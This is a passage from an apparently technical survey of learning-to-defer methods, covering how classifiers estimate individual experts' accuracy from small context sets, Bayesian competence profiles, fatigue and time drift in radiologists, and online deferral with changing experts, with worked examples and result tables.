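$$\psi_e = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \gamma(x_b, y_b, m_b).$$

The average doesn't depend on the order of the answers. The system then calculates the deferral score $g_\perp(x, \psi_e)$ from the case and this summary, while the class scores depend only on the case. Training uses the softmax loss, summed over the experts who answered each case, and these experts can differ from case to case. Tailor and colleagues proved that this loss and a one-vs-all version are both consistent. With softmax, the estimate of $q_e(x)$ can still go above 1.

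A plain average gives every past answer the same weight. Suppose a radiologist's context set has 40 chest scans, of which she got 38 right, and 10 bone scans, of which she got 5 right. She is right on 86% of the whole set, but that figure is a poor guide to the next bone scan. A second version of L2D-Pop uses cross-attention, which compares the new case with each past case and gives more weight to the similar ones. If each bone scan gets a weight of 0.08 and each chest scan 0.005, the weights sum to 1 and her weighted accuracy is

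$$5 \times 0.08 + 38 \times 0.005 = 0.59.$$

The real system weights lists of numbers instead of right-or-wrong marks, but the effect is similar.

The plain average can also keep some of this detail, because one number in the list can represent performance on bone scans and another performance on chest scans. Attention should matter more when an expert's strengths are too fine-grained for a short list. To test this, Tailor and colleagues grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories. Each simulated expert knew three of the five classes in each of four categories, 12 classes in all. The context set contained only the broad labels, so the system had to use the images to work out, for example, which kinds of vehicle an expert knew. Attention was more accurate than the plain average, and its advantage over a third approach, fine-tuning, was larger.

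In the fine-tuning version, training produces a model of the average expert. For each new expert, the system then trains the model for a few more steps on her context set. This needs no special architecture, but it takes longer per expert than a single pass through a set encoder. When the context set is small, it is also hard to fit the model to her without losing what it learned from the other experts. Tailor and colleagues also tried a method that simulates fine-tuning during training, but found it hard to keep both the classifier and the deferral rule accurate.

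If a new expert has no past answers, the fine-tuned version treats her as average. The set encoder has no guaranteed behaviour with an empty context set, but in tests it kept nearly 99% of cases for the classifier. Tailor and colleagues consider this a safe default, and it is if the newcomer might be poor. But if the typical expert is right on 85% of certain cases and the classifier on 75%, leaving those cases to the classifier loses ten correct answers per 100. They suggest training a second model of the average expert for such newcomers. A hospital could also give the system a new doctor's years of practice and certifications, though experience is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

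The main tests used simulated experts on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and the HAM10000 skin lesions. Each expert was always right on one class, or on five classes for traffic signs. On the other classes, the expert gave the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed. Ten experts supplied the training answers. For testing, Tailor and colleagues replaced five of them with new ones. The context sets had 50 answers, or 140 for skin lesions.

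L2D-Pop had its largest advantage over the average-expert system when $p$ was 0.1 and the experts differed most. The advantage shrank as $p$ rose and the experts became more alike. The version with a set encoder gained more than the fine-tuned one. However, at $p = 0.1$ an expert on CIFAR-10 is right on only about 27% of images, including lucky guesses. Radiologists at one hospital are much more accurate and alike, so L2D-Pop would probably have a smaller advantage with them.

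### An expert-aware correctness head

L2D-Pop needs only 50 answers from a new expert, but training it takes many answers from each earlier expert. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces this requirement by predicting most of those answers. The approach is similar to filling in one known expert's missing answers, but it uses a single model for all the experts.

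The model predicts whether expert $e$ will be right on case $x$ as follows:

1. An ordinary image classifier learns from all the reference labels. Its weights are then frozen, and its features (the numbers it uses to represent an image) serve as input for everything that follows.
2. For each case in the context set, the model joins the image features to numerical codes for the reference label and the expert's label. A self-attention layer then lets the representation of each past answer take account of the others.
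3. Cross-attention compares the features of the new image with these past answers and combines them, giving most weight to the relevant ones. The result is a summary $\psi_e$ of the expert that is specific to the new case.
4. The correctness head takes in $\psi_e$ and the new image's features, and outputs a probability $u_e(x)$ that the expert will be right. The system rounds this to "right" or "wrong".

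The head is expert-aware because it takes $\psi_e$ as an input, so it can make different predictions for two radiologists with different context sets, even on the same scan.

On images the expert has answered, the supervised loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted probability that she was right and whether she was. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if she was right and 2.30 if she was wrong.

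Most images have no answer from the expert. For these, the model is trained with a consistency loss on two copies of the image, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted, as in one version of Hemmer and colleagues' method. The loss uses the model's prediction for the first copy only if the model is at least 95% sure that she will be right or at least 95% sure that she will be wrong. A prediction of 0.97 becomes a target of 1 for the second copy, and if the prediction for that copy is 0.70, the loss is $-\log 0.70 = 0.36$. If the prediction for the first copy is 0.90, the image adds nothing to the consistency loss. The full loss sums the supervised and consistency losses over all experts, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the consistency loss.

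The trained model then turns the head's predictions into artificial answers, or pseudo-labels, for every image and every expert, using the same rule that Hemmer and colleagues applied to one expert. L2D-Pop then trains on these answers, reusing the encoder that summarised the context sets. At test time, L2D-Pop receives 50 past answers from the expert on duty.

### Results with ten simulated experts

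Ramgolam and colleagues tested the method with ten simulated experts on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). Each expert was always right on 8 of the 10 classes, or 34 of the 43 in GTSRB, and always wrong on the rest. The experts' strengths differed but overlapped. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system in per cent. The average-expert system learned from all the experts' pooled answers.

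| Dataset | Answers per expert | Classifier alone | Average expert | Fine-tuning | Set encoder | Set encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| GTSRB | 86 | 74.8 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.3% to about 89%, close to what the same system reached when given all of the simulated experts' real answers. Most of the gain came from having experts at all, since the average-expert system, which doesn't distinguish between them, already reached 85.8%. Adapting to each expert added about three points on CIFAR-10 and between one and three on the other two datasets.

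Ramgolam and colleagues also made the classifier weak on purpose. They gave it only two convolutional blocks because a modern network would be almost perfect on CIFAR-10, leaving no cases worth deferring to the expert. But the features for the correctness head came from a much larger network trained to classify the same photographs. That network would probably have beaten the whole human-AI system by itself, so the 12.5-point gain is weak evidence of how much a good classifier would benefit.

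When each expert knew only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, L2D-Pop did worse than its own classifier, by 3.6 points with attention and 0.9 without. Never deferring would have avoided this loss, so L2D-Pop must have overestimated the experts' accuracy on some cases. The average-expert system lost 11.8 points. When each expert knew five classes, L2D-Pop gained 4.9 points with attention and 4.4 without, while the average-expert system still lost 3.8. Adapting to the individual expert therefore helped most when experts were weak or middling, because it avoided many bad deferrals.

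### Real experts are not always right or always wrong

These simulated experts never vary on a class, which suits the method because its consistency loss assumes that similar images lead to the same result. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that the first labels must be clean, with the expert consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image, and that inconsistent answers in such a small set can do disproportionate harm. The radiologist who is right on 70% of rare scans doesn't meet this condition for any kind of rare scan. Ten rare scans in her context set would give about seven right answers and three wrong ones, with nothing in the images to explain the difference.

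The 0.95 threshold is also a problem when an expert's true probability of being right on a group of cases is lower, say 0.85. A well-calibrated head never reaches 0.95 on those cases, so the unlabelled images add nothing to training. They contribute only when the head is overconfident, and the consistency loss then trains it to be more overconfident. If the distorted copies look blurred or low in contrast, they could also train the head to ignore image quality when predicting whether an expert is right, although people make more mistakes on poor images.

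Rounding the output distorts the correctness probability, just as it does with a single expert. A hospital could instead compare the unrounded $u_e(x)$ directly with the classifier's probability. But there is no evidence yet that an output of 0.8 means the expert is right 80% of the time. Ramgolam and colleagues measured system accuracy and the experts' accuracy on deferred cases, and give no calibration result for the head.

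### Combining a prior with a few answers

A context set of 50 answers spread evenly over ten classes has only five answers per class. If an expert gets two of her five melanoma cases right, those five answers alone suggest an accuracy of 40% on melanoma. But an expert who is right 80% of the time will get two or fewer out of five right about 6% of the time. In a department with ten such experts and ten diseases, we should therefore expect about six results this bad by chance.

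The remedy for a short record, adding imaginary cases at the group's average, works for a single class too. In Bayesian terms, the imaginary cases are the prior. If doctors in general find about 80% of melanomas, a prior worth ten cases has 8 right and 2 wrong. Adding the real answers gives 10 right and 5 wrong, so the estimate is

$$\frac{8 + 2}{10 + 5} = 0.67.$$

The choice of estimate can decide who answers. If the classifier's top answer has probability 0.60, the Bayesian estimate of 0.67 would send the case to the expert, whereas the 0.40 from the raw count would leave it with the classifier.

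The prior matters less as answers accumulate. If she kept getting 40% right, the estimate of her accuracy would be 0.47 after 50 answers and 0.41 after 500. With a stronger prior, equivalent to 80 right and 20 wrong answers, the estimate would be 0.78 after the first five answers, and a hospital that used that prior would be slow to notice a poor doctor.

In general, the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ for class $k$, which act as the imaginary right and wrong answers. If the expert was right on $t_k$ of $n_k$ past cases of that class, her estimated accuracy is

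$$\mu_k = \frac{\alpha_k + t_k}{\alpha_k + \beta_k + n_k}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{\mu_k(1 - \mu_k)}{\alpha_k + \beta_k + n_k + 1},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. In the melanoma example it is 0.014, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. The estimates and variances for all classes together make up the expert's competence profile. Unlike a learned summary such as $\psi_e$, a person can read it and check it.

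*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposed Bayesian modelling of this kind to overcome the limits of earlier methods for unseen experts. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a competence profile and explains why L2D-Pop can fail. Papernotes' third-party summary of that paper adds that the prior can come from an expert's own estimate of her accuracy. Doctors' confidence is often a poor guide, so such a prior should carry only as much weight as a few imaginary cases.

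### Why fixed class positions fail for unfamiliar experts

L2D-Pop represents each class by a fixed position or code in its input. Suppose there are seven types of skin lesion, melanoma is class 3, and every dermatologist in the training data is best at class 3. The network can learn to defer when a doctor's entry for class 3 shows a strong record, and this shortcut works well for those dermatologists. But if a new doctor is best at class 6, the network may not defer to her on cases she would get right, because its training included no examples linking a strong record on class 6 to deferral.

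The best possible rule makes the same decision however the classes are named. If we swap the names of classes 3 and 6 in the classifier's output, the reference labels and the expert's record, the expert and the classifier are each as likely to be right on a given case as before, so the decision should stay the same. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* proves that its own design always has this property and that encoders like L2D-Pop's generally do not.

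The method guarantees the property by removing the class names before the deferral network sees anything. Papernotes lists the six numbers that remain:

- the classifier's probability for its own top class, and for the class the expert is best at;
- the expert's estimated accuracy on the classifier's top class, and its variance;
- her estimated accuracy on her best class, and its variance.

Suppose the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.55 and an ordinary mole 0.35. The expert is the doctor from the melanoma example, who has also got ten out of ten moles right. With the same prior, her estimated accuracy on moles is 18/20 = 0.90, with a variance of 0.004. The six numbers are 0.55, 0.35, 0.67, 0.014, 0.90 and 0.004. If the top class were eczema and her best class psoriasis, the same six numbers would lead to the same decision.

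The six numbers leave out some useful information. If the classifier gives two diseases similar probabilities and the expert's best class is a third, the numbers don't include her accuracy on the classifier's second choice. They also omit class names, which are sometimes informative because a disease may be hard for nearly everyone. A hospital can restore this information by using a different prior for each class. The proof also covers only a consistent renaming of the classes, and a new doctor may differ from her colleagues in ways that don't fit this pattern.

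### Training without an expert answer on every case

The profile also makes training cheaper. L2D-Pop compares the expert's answer with the reference label on every training case. According to Papernotes, Identity-Free Deferral uses only the context sets, so on a dataset of 11,959 blood cell images it needs 120 answers per expert instead of 11,959. Its loss for case $x$ with reference label $y$ is

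$$L_{\text{IFD}} = -\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[k_e^* = y]\,\max(0,\ \mu_y - \kappa\sigma_y)\,\log s_\perp,$$

where $k_e^*$ is the class on which the expert is estimated to be most accurate and $\kappa$ is a setting. In the ordinary softmax loss, the second term counts only when the expert was right on that case. Here it counts when the case belongs to her best class, with a weight equal to a cautious estimate of her accuracy. With $\kappa = 1$, the doctor's accuracy of 0.90 on moles becomes a weight of about 0.83. Without this caution, the system deferred too often on the strength of noisy profiles.

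With this shortcut, the deferral option's weight, averaged over cases that look alike, is at most 0.83 times the probability of a mole, which is always less than the probability of the classifier's top class. So if training reached its exact minimum, the deferral score would never be the highest, even for an expert who is right on 90% of every class. A department can still rank cases by this score and move a threshold to choose how many to hand over, but the score is not a correctness probability. The profile is a better source for $q_e(x)$, because averaging $\mu_k$ with the classifier's probabilities as weights gives the confusion-matrix estimate.

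That estimate has the familiar weakness of ignoring differences between cases of the same class, such as clear and blurred scans. It also takes many answers to be sure of even a coarse profile. Papernotes reports a guarantee that the method will identify an expert's true best class with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the context set has

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

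cases from each of $K$ classes, where $\Delta$ is the gap between her best class and the next. For seven classes, a gap of 0.2 and 95% certainty, $n$ is 282, or nearly 2,000 answers in total. The guarantee covers the worst case and smaller sets will often do, but 120 answers can easily pick the wrong class.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) assigns cases without training a deferral network. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each case instead of a single one. If the set shows that the classifier is unsure, the method chooses an expert using scores from a small assessment of each one. On two datasets with several experts, it was at least as accurate as trained deferral systems and needed up to 91.3% fewer expert answers. A new expert still has to take the assessment first.

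### Results with human annotators

Tests with simulated experts support the explanation based on fixed positions. Papernotes reports system accuracy averaged over different shares of deferred cases. On skin lesions, with experts whose accuracy varied a lot between classes, Identity-Free Deferral scored 0.80 for new experts who resembled those in training and 0.77 for those who did not, while L2D-Pop fell from 0.78 to 0.73. On blood cells, Identity-Free Deferral fell from 0.81 to 0.80, and the two versions of L2D-Pop fell from 0.78 and 0.77 to 0.74. When experts' accuracy varied little between classes, all the methods did about equally well.

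The real people's answers come from ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted photographs in sixteen categories. In the table, the figures for annotators unlike those in training come from Papernotes, and the figures for annotators similar to those in training come from Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID*. The scores are the same kind of average, in per cent, and higher noise levels mean stronger distortion. The last column shows a system fitted to a fixed group of experts, without context sets.

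| Annotators | Noise level | Identity-Free Deferral | L2D-Pop, plain average | L2D-Pop, attention | Fixed experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 95 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 66 |
| | 110 | 72 | 69 | 68 | 62 |
| | 125 | 64 | 62 | 59 | 54 |
| Unlike training | 125 | 66 | 63 | 61 | – |

Most of the improvement comes from using a context set at all. The plain version of L2D-Pop beats the fixed-expert system by seven to nine points, and Identity-Free Deferral adds another one to three. These results are better evidence for context sets than any of the simulations, because real annotators made the mistakes.

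The evidence that the new method works better with unfamiliar people is weaker. At noise level 125, its lead over the plain version of L2D-Pop is two points for similar annotators and three for unfamiliar ones, and rounding alone could produce that one-point difference. All three methods scored higher with the unfamiliar annotators, so these people can't have been much harder to predict. The large drops that fixed class positions are supposed to cause appear only with simulated experts.

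Attention made L2D-Pop worse in all four rows, although it had helped when simulated experts knew particular classes within a broad category. It bases each prediction mainly on the few past cases that resemble the new one. In the bone scan example, ten answers carried 80% of the weight. With a small context set, the noise from relying on so few answers can easily outweigh the benefit of using more similar cases, so a department with 50 answers per radiologist would probably do better with the plain average or a Bayesian profile.

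## Accuracy that changes with fatigue, time and the system's own routing

A context set reflects how accurate an expert was when she gave the answers in it. Her accuracy may be different by the end of a shift. The deferral system can also change her accuracy through the cases it sends her and the information it shows her about them.

### How much accuracy changes during a day

Alshabibi (2022), in *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms*, compared readings by 197 radiologists at different times of day. Specificity, the share of healthy women a radiologist correctly clears, was 82.74% from 8 to 10 a.m., 71.70% from 10 a.m. to noon, 81.39% in mid-afternoon and 73.95% after 4 p.m. On 40 normal mammograms, the difference between the two morning periods amounts to four or five extra false alarms. The radiologists' ability to locate cancers did not clearly change.

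Steadily increasing fatigue wouldn't produce this up-and-down pattern, and the study design can't show that any one radiologist changed. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the readings took place at workshops during annual conferences from 2013 to 2017, on test sets of 20 abnormal and 40 normal cases. There were 197 assessments, so each radiologist seems to have taken part once. The late-morning group may have included more people who flag scans readily.

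In a smaller experiment for the same thesis, ten radiologists read a test set without a break. The experienced ones found more of the cancers towards the end and the less experienced ones found fewer, so a single fatigue curve wouldn't fit both groups.

The changes were much smaller in data from routine screening. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. They defined a batch as a run of readings less than 15 minutes apart. After they adjusted for time of day and differences between radiologists, sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) fell from 88.6% at the 10th scan in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th. Specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. True sensitivity must be lower throughout, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist who read the scan had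 flagged it.

Because cancer is rare in screening, the share of correct readings rose by about one percentage point over those 140 scans. An estimated probability of being correct that treats all errors alike would therefore show these radiologists improving while they missed more cancers. A system that uses such estimates late in a batch needs to give missed cancers extra weight.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the change. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a comparison of time-of-day effects in more than 40,000 three-dimensional mammograms and a larger number of ordinary ones. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, less experienced radiologists reading the three-dimensional mammograms recalled more women later in the day, and more of those recalls were false alarms. The Norwegian radiologists, however, flagged fewer women as a batch went on. A 2011 conference paper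 is titled *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*. A system therefore has to learn how fatigue affects its own experts rather than assume a standard pattern.

### A correctness probability that depends on time

If an expert's accuracy drifts, the correctness probability needs a time index. Write $M_t$ for the answer she gives to the $t$-th case of a session:

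$$q_t(x) = P(M_t = Y \mid x).$$

Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, so $p(x)$ has no time index, and the system defers when $q_t(x) \ge p(x)$. Suppose an expert is right on 85% of a certain kind of case in the morning and 65% in the afternoon, and the classifier is right on 70%. A system that uses only her average of 75% sends her all of these cases and gets 75 in 100 right. If it sends her only the morning cases and leaves the afternoon cases to the classifier, it gets 77.5 in 100 right. Changes in her accuracy matter for deferral only when they change who is more likely to be right. If her accuracy fell only to 75% in the afternoon, she would still beat the classifier all day, and tracking the time would not improve the system's accuracy.

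Mou and colleagues built two systems that estimate deferral this way. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for each position in the session, so the output for the 40th case is trained on what the expert did with 40th cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. At each step, the network receives the features of the new case and whether the expert was right on the most recent case with a known result. During training, it receives the expert's result on every case. In use, it receives results only for deferred cases and reuses the latest one until the next deferral.

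Both versions sum the softmax loss over the steps of the session. Mou and colleagues proved that this summed loss is still consistent when the expert drifts. As before, converting the deferral output to $q_t(x)$ can give values above 1.

### Tests with drifting annotators

To test the systems on CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues took accuracy curves from three real annotators in CIFAR-10H, each of whom had labelled 200 images in a row. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session and declined in the second half. For each curve, Mou and colleagues simulated an expert whose accuracy followed it over 50 steps and was the same for every image at a given step. In a further test, they replayed the annotators' real answers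 in their original order. The table gives system accuracy in per cent.

| System | 454, simulated | 1004, simulated | 54, simulated | 454, real answers | 1004, real answers | 54, real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deferral | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| One output per step | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 95.6 |
| Recurrent network | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 96.1 |
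| Recurrent, no feedback | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 96.0 |

With simulated experts, the recurrent network beat ordinary deferral by 0.9 to 3.3 points. With replayed answers from real people, it did so by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the 0.8 could be chance. The replay shows that the method can work when people find some images harder than others, which the simulation left out.

The accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that Mou and colleagues later replayed, so the system had already learned roughly when each annotator would become less accurate. The replay therefore doesn't show that the method can predict a new session. Someone who stops paying attention after 120 images on Monday may not do so on Tuesday. The three annotators were also unusual. Only 18 of the 2,571 people in CIFAR-10H became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the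 second half of their session, and annotator 454 failed four of ten attention checks.

This also explains why live feedback helped so little. Without feedback on the expert's results, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points, which was within the range of chance variation. The network could estimate the expert's likely accuracy from the position in the session alone.

Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the pattern the system had learned. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five steps without retraining the system. During those steps, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators. This made up for only part of the loss, and for annotator 1004 the recurrent network's lead over ordinary deferral still shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74.

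Sessions longer than those used in training caused more trouble. When the simulated version of annotator 54 worked ten extra steps at an accuracy 10 percentage points lower than at step 50, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral. The version with one output per step reused its last output and still did slightly better than ordinary deferral. A hospital whose shifts vary in length might do better with this simpler system.

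### A simulated radiologist's week

Mou and colleagues also tested the systems on CheXpert, a public collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays. They took the pattern of drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each preliminary report with the version a senior colleague had corrected. Similarity between the two versions fell over each working day and partly recovered around lunchtime, with weaker recoveries late in the week. Because the study measured similarity rather than diagnostic accuracy, they kept the shape of the curve and rescaled it to the range of accuracy that real radiologists had shown on CheXpert, 69.5% to 88.5%.

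The drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so the researchers amplified it. They doubled the differences between weekdays and, for the general group of trainees, multiplied the swings within each day by six. The simulated expert's accuracy then ranged from 50% to 100%.

With this expert, adapting to time raised the system's AUC from 0.792 to 0.837, averaged over 14 findings. The recurrent version reached 0.836. With a curve from trainees in the emergency department, the AUC rose from 0.774 to 0.807. Mou and colleagues describe the amplified curves as a stress test, and the results are best read that way. The systems can follow an expert whose accuracy changes a lot over time, but the unamplified curve suggests that many radiologists' accuracy doesn't change enough for adapting to matter.

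### When deferral itself causes the fatigue

In these tests the expert's accuracy follows the clock, however many cases she reads. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make it depend on workload instead. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases $\rho$ that the expert has read in the session, and a cases-read curve gives her accuracy:

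$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \rho \le \rho_1 \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \rho > \rho_1 \end{cases}$$

The expert starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ after $\rho_1$ cases, then declines towards $w_{\text{base}}$. She is halfway down after $\rho_2$ cases, and $k$ sets how steep the fall is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' example curves, with a session of 100 cases, she starts at 90%, reaches 100% after she has read five cases, and falls to about 96% after 20 and 73% after 60. She doesn't recover until the next session.

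When an expert tires, each case deferred to her makes her less accurate on later ones. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of her first 20 cases and 75% of the rest. The classifier has a 0.93 chance of being right on the current scan, and many scans where its chance is only 0.70 will arrive later. The ordinary rule, which considers one case at a time, would wrongly send her the current scan to gain two percentage points. That would use up one of her 20 fresh readings, and on one of the later, difficult scans she would be 20 points more accurate fresh than tired.

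FALCON therefore learns to plan over a whole session. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a network makes decisions in thousands of simulated sessions and is adjusted to get more final answers right. Its inputs are the current case and the number of cases the expert has read. Training also includes a penalty that grows whenever the expert's share of the work leaves a chosen range. A range of 55% to 65%, for example, gives a coverage of about 40%.

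Each simulated session uses a new, randomly drawn fatigue curve, so the network learns to handle people who tire differently. Because it never receives an expert's results, it can't adapt to someone who tires unusually fast.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, pictures labelled by emotion, and two sets of medical images. It was more accurate than four earlier methods, including L2D-Pop, at every level of coverage. All the experts were simulated, and at a given workload each was equally likely to be right on every image. Their fatigue was also severe. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy peaked at 80–100% and declined towards 40–50% during a session of up to 200 images, whereas the Norwegian radiologists' sensitivity fell by less than three points over 140 scans.

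FALCON also had the highest accuracy in a test where the expert's accuracy stayed above 80%, so its lead probably doesn't come entirely from tracking fatigue. Some of it may come from the training method or from how the earlier methods controlled coverage.

Real fatigue presumably depends on both the clock and the workload. A radiologist who reads nothing all afternoon is still less fresh at five o'clock than at nine, and a system that sends her fewer scans does spare her some effort. Neither approach models both. (Limits on how many cases each expert can take, and the queues that result, matter most when several experts share the work.)

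### Learning while experts come and go

Both methods are trained before deployment. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) instead train the system on live cases, while experts arrive, leave and change.

For each case, the system receives a list of available experts. It either classifies the case itself or passes it to one of them, and is then told only whether the resulting answer was right. If it wrongly predicts "pneumonia", it isn't told the correct diagnosis or whether any expert would have given it. Machine learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine (or "one-armed bandit") he plays.

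To learn about the other options, the system has to try them. On the $t$-th case it takes its preferred option with probability $1 - \gamma_t$ and otherwise chooses at random among all the options, including the preferred one. The exploration rate is

$$\gamma_t = \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, t^{-1/3}\right),$$

which is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth. With four classes and three experts there are seven options. At the 1,000th case, an expert the system doesn't prefer has a 0.10/7 chance of being chosen, about 1 in 70. If she is chosen, her result counts 70 times in the update, the same kind of weighting that DeSalvo and colleagues use when buying answers.

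Four of those seven random options are classes, so the system would also give some patients a random diagnosis. A hospital would have to limit exploration to the choice of expert, which changes the method.

Dang and colleagues prove that regret, the expected total loss beyond that of the best fixed rule of the same type, grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ cases. The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

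Under a further condition, regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average regret per case takes four times as many cases. The condition gives each class a weight equal to its probability and each expert a weight of one minus her expected cost. If asking her is free, that weight is her chance of being right. On every case, one option must hold nearly all the total weight, at least 99% if $T$ is 10,000. But the class weights sum to 1, and an expert who is free to ask and right 90% of the time adds 0.9. Since no single weight can exceed 1, no option can then hold more than 1/1.9, or 53%, of the total. The faster guarantee therefore applies only when every available expert is almost useless.

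The general guarantee assumes that a single linear scoring rule fits every case well enough, and that the experts' accuracy doesn't depend on the system's choices. The second assumption excludes the fatigue that FALCON models. The guarantee also compares the system with a fixed rule, so if an expert's accuracy changes over time and nothing in the case record reflects the change, even the best fixed rule may be poor.

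Dang and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 news articles in four categories. Three simulated experts each knew two categories and guessed on the other two, and their expertise shifted to different categories over time. The system learned to route articles selectively as the experts' availability and expertise changed. However, the experiment used a different update rule from the one in the theory and explored more than the theory covers, so it doesn't test the guarantee directly.

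### Recoveries the system can't observe

Any system that updates $q_e(x)$ from live results gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it sends to her. If it overestimates her accuracy, it sends her cases and can use her mistakes to correct the estimate. An underestimate can persist indefinitely, because the system stops sending her the cases that could correct it.

Suppose a classifier is right on 75% of cases of a certain kind, and a radiologist's accuracy on those cases falls from 85% to 65% during a bad week. The system detects the drop and stops sending them to her. When her accuracy returns to 85%, the system has no new results from her to show it, so it leaves all 200 such cases a day to the classifier, which gets 20 fewer right than she would.

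Mou and colleagues point out this problem and suggest that the system occasionally defer to gather feedback. If it sent her 5% of those cases at random, she would read ten a day. This would add one error a day while her accuracy was still 65%. After she recovered, she would get about 34 of 40 cases right over four days, instead of the 26 expected at 65%, which is strong enough evidence to start deferring to her again. A more cautious hospital could ask her to read the ten cases but keep using the classifier's answers, or give her old cases with known labels. Either would take her time but wouldn't add errors.

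Exploration can't help if the correct answers arrive too late. Tiredness changes within hours, but biopsy results can take days and follow-up can take years. Even a ten-case delay, the longest that Mou and colleagues tested, cut the contribution of feedback for annotator 454 from 0.36 points to 0.15. Randomly reversing 30% of the results cut it only to 0.27. Radiology departments will therefore have to rely mostly on the time of day and the number of cases read to track changes within a shift. Live results are more useful for slow changes, such as a trainee's progress over several months.

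### Harder cases and a different mix

A deferral system keeps the cases its classifier finds easy, and people often find those easy too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a classifier that decides whether wildlife photographs contain an animal. The classifier deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. Volunteers had labelled images from this collection with about 96% accuracy, but 198 people recruited online were right only 58.4% of the time on 80 of the deferred images, shown with no message about the AI. The gap between the two human figures is large, though they aren't strictly comparable because the people were different and the 80 images were a specially balanced set.

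An expert's average accuracy can fall in this way even when her skill hasn't changed. The radiologist from the first section is right on 95% of common cases and 70% of rare ones, so she averages 90% when a fifth of her cases are rare. If deferral raises the share of rare cases to half, her average drops to 82.5%. A system that tracks only her recent average would treat the drop as fatigue and send her fewer cases. A system with a good estimate of $q_e(x)$ for each kind of case would not, because her accuracy on each kind is the same as before.

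The mix of cases can also change $q_e(x)$ itself. Backmann and colleagues describe the prevalence effect, in which people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Suppose 1,000 screening scans include six cancers, and the classifier clears 700 scans without missing any. The 300 scans left for the radiologist contain all six, so cancer is more than three times as common in her pile. She may then flag suspicious areas more readily, even on scans identical to those she used to clear, and so find more cancers but raise more false alarms. Her answers from before the system was introduced won't predict this change, so the hospital should keep collecting new ones.

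### Telling people that the AI deferred

Most evaluations of deferral combine the classifier's answers with answers that people gave earlier, when no AI was involved. This assumes that people would answer the same way if they knew the AI had passed the case to them.

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption by varying the message shown with each deferred image. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.9% when participants were told that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. The participants weren't experts, but two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred.

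A newer experiment with clinicians found a harmful effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients in written cases, which were based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. The clinicians worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. For 134 of the clinicians, the AI withheld any prediction that was likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician on that condition. Its predictions for the other conditions stayed visible.

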